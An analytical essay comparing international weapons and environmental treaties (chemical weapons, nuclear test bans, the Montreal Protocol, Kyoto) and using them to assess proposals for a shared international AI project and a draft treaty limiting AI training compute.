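Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2017. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, Britain accuses Russia of using the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018. Britain also says that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a similar substance in 2020, and that Russian troops use riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention.

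Ukraine published its own investigation that month. Britain says OPCW staff confirmed that the methods met their standards, and wants the agency to independently identify who was responsible. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, but it is still a member of the organization and can veto penalties in the UN Security Council. The OPCW therefore has little means of punishing a great power, even when it can gather evidence against one.

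### Two nuclear tests measured together

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States put off ratifying the treaty, partly because it suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, but explosions of the same size produce stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others.

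The two governments tackled this problem in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an explosion at the American test site in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured one at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. They placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Scientists could then compare this result with estimates from distant seismometers.

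Egel and Vaynman use such joint experiments to show that governments can change their minds about how much information they need. They link the experiments to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the 1988 experiment was for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules and finally brought that treaty into force. The experiment probably helped, but the Cold War was ending, which also made agreement easier.

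### A monitoring network without a binding ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty goes much further and forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. Its planned monitoring network has 337 facilities, and more than 300 are already working. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, others pick up sound waves in the oceans or the atmosphere, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six tests North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Countries also use its data for tsunami warnings.

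Some governments did not want to be bound by the nuclear test ban treaty while others remained free to test, so negotiators made the rule for its entry into force unusually strict. It takes effect only after 44 listed countries, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

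The rule would be hard to satisfy even if nearly every government liked the treaty. Suppose each of the 44 has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. If ratification by any 40 were enough, the chance would be about 93 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since India and Pakistan watch each other closely, but the example shows how much power the rule gives a few reluctant governments. CERN could have started even if any one of its founders had stayed out.

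India objected that the ban would let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals with no deadline for giving them up. Those powers had already carried out about 2,000 tests, so they had less to learn from another one than a country still designing its first weapons. Even so, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the country might one day need to test its ageing warheads.

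The nuclear test ban treaty makes it possible to compare the same governments' willingness to build a monitoring network together and to accept a limit on their own weapons testing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have joined the organisation that is building the network but are not bound by the ban. The United States pays the largest share of the organisation's costs and hosts more of the planned facilities than any other country. From 2001 the Bush administration continued to pay for monitoring but refused to fund preparations for on-site inspections. When Russia withdrew its ratification, it said it would keep running its monitoring stations.

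This supports the argument that states are more willing to build an instrument together than to accept limits on themselves, but only for some states. About 180 countries have both ratified the ban and supported the network, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined neither. Governments designed the network to enforce a ban, so it might never have existed without the treaty.

Because the nuclear test ban treaty is not in force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection after a suspicious event. In 2019 an American intelligence official said that Russia had probably carried out very small tests, which Russia denied, and the treaty's monitoring network cannot reliably settle such cases. Still, the treaty has had some use. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea announced a nuclear test. Governments had their own reasons not to test, including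 better computer simulations, but a test would also have broken a widely accepted norm, and the network would probably have detected it.

### Comparing the three bans

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what members give up | Apparently low, though the Soviet Union kept a large programme | Low for most members, higher for some without nuclear weapons | Low for most members, high for countries that may want new warheads |
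| Inspection | None | Declarations, routine visits and a right to demand inspections at short notice | Remote monitoring now, with on-site inspections only once the treaty is in force |
| Benefits for members | A loosely worded promise of scientific exchange | Trade in certain chemicals and help if attacked | Monitoring data, which countries can get by signing without ratifying |
| Result | In force, with four support staff | In force, with a permanent agency | Not in force, with most of the network built |

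The value governments placed on each weapon helps explain which bans took effect. Governments accepted the biological and chemical bans when many of them saw little use for those weapons, and most of the countries holding up the test ban have nuclear weapons or have shown an interest in them. Intrusive inspection does not explain the difference. The chemical convention has the most demanding inspections of the three and almost every country has joined it, while much of the monitoring for the test ban happens outside the country under suspicion.

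Inspection matters more after a ban takes effect. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for two decades without a routine inspection under the Biological Weapons Convention. Syria also cheated, but the OPCW had already removed most of its chemicals and could keep asking about the gaps in its declaration. The two governments differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show exactly how much the inspectors achieved.

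Benefits seem to encourage ratification most when governments can withhold them from countries that do not ratify. American chemical companies would have lost sales if the Senate had rejected the chemical convention. The United States has not ratified the test ban, but it still gets the monitoring data as a signatory. The rules for when a treaty takes effect also matter. If the test ban had needed any 65 ratifications, as the chemical convention did, it would have taken effect within about five years. It would not have bound the United States, China or India, but they could not have blocked it and would have had to decide whether to stay outside a working ban.

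## The Montreal Protocol and how unusual its success is

Unlike the nuclear test ban, the Montreal Protocol is in force, and every country has ratified it. It requires them to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol has no inspectors, only a small secretariat in Nairobi that collects countries' own reports. Besides restricting the chemicals, it provides money for poorer members and bans members from trading the chemicals with non-members, which makes it partly a mixed institution.

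### From a research agreement to a ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing.

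In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to study ozone depletion, share information and meet again. The convention set no limits, but it included a procedure for adding them later. In May, British scientists published evidence of a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole".

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It was to take effect once at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals had ratified it, which happened in time for January 1989. The first limits were modest, but members soon tightened them:

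| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in industrial countries | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve use by 1998 | Poorer countries get ten extra years |
| London, 1990 | End use by 2000 | Members add more chemicals and create a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End use by 1996 | Members add HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already ended | Members agree to cut HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs but warm the climate |

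Members can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list without a new round of ratifications. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, as long as it includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones. A government that accepted the mild limits of 1987 therefore accepted a procedure that could make them much stricter. Adding a new chemical still requires each country's consent.

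### What has happened to the ozone layer

The Ozone Secretariat reports that members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

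The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air and prolonged the damage. NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman estimated the hole would have been roughly 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

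The most serious known violation was revealed in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, though countries had reported almost no production for years. A second study, in 2019, used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or slightly more of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. But some of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will leak out over decades. Montzka said nobody knew how much, according to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*.

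By monitoring the atmosphere, scientists detected cheating that was missing from countries' reports, and no inspectors had to enter factories. But it took about six years, and scientists could locate the source only because there were stations nearby. In November 2026 members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on terms for the countries that would host them. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. Scientists are still trying to explain why the air contains more of the gas HFC-23 than countries' reports account for.

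The protocol still allows some damage to the ozone layer because it exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions of these chemicals are slowing the layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade.

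### How trade penalties changed the decision

Barrett credits the protocol's trade rules with deterring countries from staying out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop buying non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods that contained CFCs. They threatened to ban goods made with CFCs even if the goods didn't contain any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but never needed to.

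The effect of such rules depends on how many countries have already joined. Suppose there are a hundred identical countries, and each loses 3 units by giving up CFCs, even after counting the benefit it gets from its own cut. Each member also loses 0.1 units in trade with every non-member, and each non-member loses the same amount with every member. A country that joins alone loses 12.9 units, 3 from giving up CFCs and 9.9 in trade with the 99 others, so it stays out. But if everyone else has joined, a country loses 3 units by joining and 9.9 by staying out. Joining becomes the better choice once 65 other countries are members. With 67 members, every outsider does better by joining, and no member does better by leaving.

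With these invented numbers, the tipping point falls near the protocol's two-thirds requirement, but the real tipping point may have been elsewhere. Requiring enough large users to join before the rules took effect could serve the same purpose, because no country had to bear the limits or cut off trade with most of the world by itself. Barrett likens joining a treaty with such trade penalties to a coordination problem. Cutting emissions remains a prisoner's dilemma, but the penalties tie it to the easier decision of whether to join.

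Cutting off trade with outsiders also hurts the members, but Barrett argues that they would still do it because of leakage. If members close their CFC factories but keep trading with outsiders, production can move abroad, and members then pay for their cuts but get less of the benefit. Banning the trade therefore protects members as well as punishing outsiders.

In the mid-1990s, Russia said it could not meet its deadline. Barrett reports that members implicitly threatened to restrict Russia's trade and that the threat worked. Donor countries also helped pay to close Russia's CFC plants, so the threat was probably not the only reason Russia complied.

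Barrett thinks that a treaty able to keep countries from staying out can also deter members from cheating, without any stronger punishment. The worst a member can plausibly do is act as if it had never joined, so a punishment large and believable enough to prevent that will also prevent smaller violations. This holds only if somebody notices the violations. The Chinese foam makers saved money for years before anyone detected what they were doing and could threaten their government with punishment.

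### Paying poorer countries to join

It took money as well as trade rules to bring in China and India. Both used few CFCs per person and expected to need many more refrigerators, and neither wanted to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In London in 1990, industrial countries agreed to pay poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set up a fund of $160 million for the first three years, rising to as much as $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

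Barrett argues that the payments made the trade penalties fair. Without them, members would have been punishing countries that harmed the ozone layer but had little interest of their own in protecting it. Paying these countries also meant that members had to ensure rich countries kept contributing, as well as that everyone cut emissions.

Payments to the fund have continued, though not always generously. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and an environmental group estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

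### The contrast with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for 38 industrial countries. According to Anomaly's summary of Barrett's argument, this let more than 150 other countries free ride and gave the 38 little assurance that their efforts would be enough.

The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalties. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit.

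Barrett criticised the climate negotiators for settling targets and dates before asking what kind of agreement they could enforce. But copying Montreal's trade rules would have been difficult. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making almost any product releases greenhouse gases, and inspecting the product doesn't reveal how much. Barrett considered it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind each traded product and feared that trying would endanger the world trading system. "Virtually impossible" was too strong, because the European Union has since begun charging importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and a few other goods, though these are only a small part of trade.

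The Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country set its own target, has no trade penalties either. The United States left it in January 2026, and that November's climate summit in Turkey ended without its usual political agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. World emissions were still about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. To follow the path that exceeds 1.5°C of warming by the least, they would have to fall by 45 per cent by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

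### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

Anomaly finds Barrett's account plausible but incomplete, because it does not explain why governments wrote the two treaties so differently. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, but replacing coal and oil was expensive, especially for people in poor countries, who spend more of their income on energy. Energy companies also had more to lose from a strict climate treaty than chemical companies had from Montreal, because CFC makers could sell the substitutes.

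In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the two treaties' costs and benefits for the United States. American officials had estimated that the Montreal limits would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. For Kyoto, Sunstein cites an estimate that the United States would have paid $325 billion for benefits of $12 billion. Both calculations depend heavily on how economists value lives and distant harm, but the difference between the treaties is so large that moderate errors would not remove it.

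This explains better than the trade penalties do why the United States wanted limits on CFCs. But trade and aid better explain why countries with less to gain followed the Protocol, and why production did not move to them. South Korea, for example, made its own CFCs and depended heavily on exports when it joined in 1992.

Substitutes were cheap partly because of the ban, too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more. It supported international limits from 1986 and then invested heavily in substitutes. The limits therefore led companies to develop substitutes, although governments might not have agreed to limits if chemists had seen no prospect of a replacement.

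The Kigali Amendment helps to separate the two explanations, large benefits at home and low costs. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone, so cutting them does not prevent skin cancer, and most of the climate benefit goes to other countries. Yet at least 164 parties have ratified the amendment, according to WMO, so large benefits at home don't seem necessary for a treaty like this. Low costs might be necessary, because companies already had alternatives to many HFCs. Countries could also use the existing fund, and they faced a ban on trading HFCs with non-members that starts in 2033.

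### How often treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examined how unusual effective treaties are. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects in numbers. It then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

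Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Hoffman and colleagues identify enforcement mechanisms as the only design choice that could make these other kinds of treaty work better.

That supports Barrett's emphasis on penalties. The benefits of trade treaties are also club goods. But governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and such treaties would look more effective even if the penalties had no effect.

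Researchers often estimate a treaty's effect by comparing members with similar countries that stayed out. This method is poorly suited to the Montreal Protocol because every country has joined, so researchers have to rely on differences in when countries joined or on models of what would have happened otherwise. The 224 studies cover a small and uneven selection of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, so researchers can't use them to estimate what proportion of all treaties fail. The studies do show that a government should not assume a new prohibition will work just because countries have signed it.

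### When keeping a promise is easy

Countries keep most of their treaty promises. Some lawyers, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that treaties need help and persuasion more than punishment. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) reply that countries may comply because their treaties require little of them, just as a household in the lake example that has never owned a motorboat would fully comply with a ban on motorboats.

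Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure the depth of a treaty by how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually gives each government more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger punishment. If governments cannot agree on one, they tend to settle for a shallower treaty and comply with it. Governments can therefore comply perfectly with a treaty while cooperating very little.

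The Kyoto Protocol partly supports this argument. Russia and Ukraine met their targets easily because their industries collapsed after 1990 and the limits allowed them to emit more than they did. Barrett similarly argues that free riding may continue inside treaties that every country joins, because members agree to do too little so that nobody wants to leave.

The early Montreal Protocol may have been fairly shallow too. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) pointed out that by 1989 many countries had cut their CFC emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. They argued that governments were largely doing what suited them anyway. The later phase-out is harder to explain this way, particularly in countries that needed outside money and had planned to expand production. Judged by depth rather than compliance, the treaty seems to have begun near what its leading members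 already wanted and then moved many of the others much further.

### Would it have been easier to build a technology together?

Barrett studied whether countries would do better to develop a clean technology together than to limit their emissions in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006). He found that free riding usually causes trouble for research agreements too, because a new technology protects the climate only if countries adopt it, and each would rather let others pay for adopting it.

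Suppose a hundred countries could each install a new technology at a cost of 9.5, and each installation brings every country a benefit of 1. If they all install it, each has a net gain of 90.5. But a country acting alone would pay 9.5 for a benefit of 1.

A treaty can hold together ten countries. Each gets 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, and if one leaves, the other nine stop because they would lose by continuing. An eleventh country would rather stay out and get the benefit of 10 without contributing. Even if countries are keen to fund the laboratory, the world's total gain from its invention, before paying for the research, is 905, a tenth of the 9,050 it would be if every country took part.

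Barrett found an exception for technologies that become more attractive as more countries use them. For example, electric cars are more useful where enough people already drive them to make charging stations worth building. Once enough countries adopt such a technology, the others want it too. The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties artificially created a similar tipping point.

Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw (2010) reached a more hopeful result in *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* In their model, research can reduce the cost of using the technology. Suppose that in the same example, research costing 2,000 cuts the cost of installing the technology from 9.5 to 0.9, and that the technology would not exist without this research. Every country then installs it for its own benefit, without a treaty, and gets 99.1.

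Countries can still free ride, because they can use the invention without helping to pay for it. Twenty-one sponsors would each pay about 95 and still gain. If one left, the other twenty would have to pay 100 each for a benefit of 99.1, so the project would stop and the country that left would lose too. A twenty-second country would do better by letting the others pay. So 79 countries pay nothing, all hundred use the technology, and the world gains 7,910 after paying for the research. If the research cost 9,000 instead of 2,000, there would be 91 sponsors for the same reason.

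Joint research therefore has a large advantage when it produces something countries will choose without being told to, and a much smaller one when using it still requires a sacrifice. Governments can't know beforehand which they will get. These models also assume that each country benefits when others use the technology, which is truer of clean power stations than of weapons.

A joint AI laboratory would resemble the hopeful case if it produced safer systems that governments and companies preferred for their own reasons, even when more dangerous ones were available. If the dangerous systems were cheaper or more powerful, the members would also need an agreement not to use them.

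## Proposals for a shared AI project and for an AI prohibition

Proposals for joint AI laboratories differ widely in how they address the danger that members or outsiders will keep building rival systems. One group has instead drafted a treaty that would stop the dangerous work without first building a laboratory.

### Who would own and control a shared project

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought in January 2026, comes with a plain-English draft treaty. The treaty's members would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out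 Taiwan so that China is more likely to join later. He leaves China out of the founding group because the United States would presumably refuse to include it.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow certain rules. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

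The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67 per cent of the votes between them, barely enough. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. It could then make major decisions alone if it didn't also need the other founders' agreement, and the draft treaty leaves that requirement out. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and this omission would be easy to fix.

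MacAskill also wants physical protection against the United States seizing the project once it succeeds. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founding country a piece. Six of the nine countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

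Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the United States to keep more control. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States led several allies in developing. In a similar AI partnership, allies would contribute money, chips, talent and energy, and companies would do much of the work. The American government would probably consult its partners without giving them formal votes. The partners could object or withdraw, but the computers would be in the United States. Belfield thinks AI has too much military value for CERN to be a good comparison, and considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

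In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage keeps the comparison with CERN and hopes that every country will eventually join. Members of this "CERN for AI" would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work on safety and agree on how to proceed. They would pool their resources to build AI well beyond human ability only after these steps, and then distribute versions of it around the world.

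Companies could begin by contributing 1 per cent of their computing power and increase their share as others did the same. Their promises could also take effect only once enough others had made them. Members would then commit little at the start, as CERN's did with its small first budget, and would have less reason to fear going first, a fear that hurt the 1946 atomic plan. But a company that contributes 3 per cent still has 97 per cent for its own systems, so members would have to decide later whether to give up their rival projects.

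Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Even a rival government could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. It could still regulate the companies and even stop them from developing more advanced models.

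Bostrom thinks this is practical because today's industry already works roughly this way, and because property law may last better than an institution governments create for the purpose. Powerful investors would also have a personal reason to defend it. But shares can carry different numbers of votes, and Bostrom's illustration includes some with one vote each and others with 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1 per cent would hold about 91 per cent of the votes. Foreign investors could then receive most of the profits but have almost no say over the AI.

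### What would happen to rival projects

MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of an international project depends on a monopoly on developing AGI and a structure that keeps the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A project with no close rival could pause for a few months at a dangerous stage without losing its lead. Members would therefore agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty makes a small exception, allowing a member to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model if the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research.

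Countries outside the project would have to accept the same limit to remain "in good standing". In return they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions to press countries to join, but cutting off AI-related trade with China would probably cost members much more than cutting off trade in refrigerators did.

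China would have to give up its own frontier AI in return for fairly little. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, China would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the project. If it joined, it could buy more, but even the entire 23 per cent on sale would not let it block a major decision alone.

The rule would be easier for the founders to accept because most of them have no frontier AI company. In this they resemble Intelsat's early members. American companies would lose their independent frontier projects, but MacAskill proposes offering one or more of them contracts for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford.

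Belfield would use the chip supply instead of a formal ban. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively, to the allied partnership. After training its own model, the partnership would pass the chips on to licensed companies and buy the next generation. A company could legally build whatever it liked, but could not keep up without the newest chips.

This approach would be easier to set up than a treaty, because only the few governments that control the chip supply would have to agree. But it would stop working if the countries left out could make enough advanced chips. Brundage thought China might compete more directly with the West on chips within several years, but called this speculative.

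Brundage leaves open whether competing with the "CERN for AI" would be illegal, because that would depend on how far the project had got and which countries had joined. Members would use surveillance and espionage to monitor outsiders. Brundage concedes that if the project had not solved safety in time, the strength of those outsiders would limit how long it could slow down.

In one version of Bostrom's proposal, several companies compete, so no company needs protection from rivals, but the race continues. In the version with a single company, the government could let that company buy its competitors and could keep advanced chips from them. A project can therefore face the problem of rivals even when governments do not run it.

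A shared project meant to end an AI race has to stop its competitors, whether by treaty, by controlling chips or by buying them out. It therefore involves much of the same prohibition that is supposed to make a prohibiting agency difficult to establish.

### How much the project achieves without the exclusivity clause

Dewey's formula for surviving several independent AI projects gives a rough idea of the clause's value. In an invented example, five projects each carry a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a joint laboratory would carry a 1 per cent risk.

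| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Five rival projects | 0.96⁵ | 82 per cent |
| The joint laboratory works alongside all five | 0.96⁵ × 0.99 | 81 per cent |
| The joint laboratory replaces three of the five | 0.96² × 0.99 | 91 per cent |
| The joint laboratory replaces all five | 0.99 | 99 per cent |
| Five rival projects share safety research, which cuts each one's risk to 3 per cent | 0.97⁵ | 86 per cent |

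In this example, a careful laboratory that replaces no rivals makes things slightly worse, because it is one more project that could go wrong. Replacing only some rivals helps considerably, so the clause can be useful without being perfect. The example leaves out the risk that whoever controls the only project will abuse that power, which MacAskill, Brundage and Belfield all worry about.

Sharing safety research is the least demanding arrangement in the table apart from doing nothing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that it might succeed even if other initiatives fail. No country wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.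 This made Soviet weapons safer without requiring either side to give up weapons.

Joint safety research would require little inspection, and countries could begin without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But it reduces risk only if developers use the results, and a company in a close race may skip a safety method that slows it down. The first two stages of Brundage's plan would have the same strength and weakness, since members could improve security and safety together while still competing to build the most capable AI.

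### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, would stop all the rivals at once. Its draft text forbids developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a system will be dangerous, so the treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train it:

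| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. People could keep using those models, but a separate limit of 10²³ operations would prevent major changes to them. The treaty would require the leading companies to work at a smaller scale than before, just as the 1922 naval treaty required governments to scrap existing warships.

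Countries would have 120 days to bring every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could leave big data centres where they were but would have to move smaller groups above this threshold. Even 16 H100s could reach the lower training limit in about a week, though they would take two years to reach the upper one.

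Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer would no longer need approval. Inspectors would check for forbidden research through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower reports. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to spot than a data centre.

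The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto. Other countries could join without getting a seat, although the council could expand. China would have much more power under this treaty than in MacAskill's project. If Beijing feared American control more than it wanted frontier AI, it might prefer an equal role in a ban to a minor stake in an American-led project. The same difference in power might make MacAskill's project easier for Washington to accept. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would end the United States' lead in AI and could expose sensitive information to inspectors.

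The draft treaty reserves some benefits for members. Only members could own or operate the more powerful groups of AI chips, and they would refuse to sell chips to non-members. If sanctions and trade controls failed to stop a country from building superintelligence, members could disrupt the work by other means. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused without any agreement, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

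Scher and colleagues do not want the ban to last forever. Before lifting it, governments might require a long record of success in AI safety research and agreement that the methods work. They might also require a globally monitored project to develop AI carefully, so the ban might end with a shared project.

### Inspecting for limits a thousand times apart

MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations is a thousand times higher than the limit at which Scher and colleagues would forbid training altogether. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a 100-day training run would need about 117,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ operations, but only about 117 to reach 10²⁴.

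Scher and colleagues consider data centres with over 100,000 such chips hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000, but it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MacAskill's limit would therefore be much easier to check, but only because it would allow so much more.

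That advantage would shrink as training methods improved. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, it falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. To keep rivals from reaching the same level of ability, MacAskill's project would have to lower its limit until inspectors were looking for groups of about a hundred chips. The draft treaty lets the project change the limit but doesn't provide for slowing the decline by restricting research.

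Brundage suggests that this may not matter if the joint project stays far enough ahead, since its AI could help defend against weaker systems. But some abilities, such as designing biological weapons, could be dangerous even when the defenders have better AI, so a shared project would eventually need inspections about as intrusive as those a ban would require.

### The designs compared

| Design | What participants give up | What they gain | Who could cheat | What others would need to check |
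|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Frontier training outside the project, unless it approves | Votes, profits and advanced chips | The United States by seizing the project, or any country by training a model secretly | Very large training runs |
| CERN for AI | Some money and computing power, and perhaps rival projects later | Better security and safety, and eventually access to the AI | A member that delays the project while running a secret one | Little at first, then rival frontier projects |
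| Allied partnership | Allies give money and resources, and companies lose first access to new chips | Access to frontier AI at a shared cost | The United States by withholding access, or buyers by smuggling chips | Where advanced chips go |
| Open investment | The host government gives up the option of taking over the company | Investors get profits and some votes | The host government by breaking its promises | How the host treats the company and its foreign owners |
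| Draft treaty against superintelligence | Large-scale training, unmonitored use of many chips and some research | Less risk of catastrophe, and continued use of existing AI | Any country with hidden chips or researchers | Chips, training runs and research |
| Joint safety research | Money, staff time and some secrecy | Better safety methods | A member that keeps its best results to itself | Very little |

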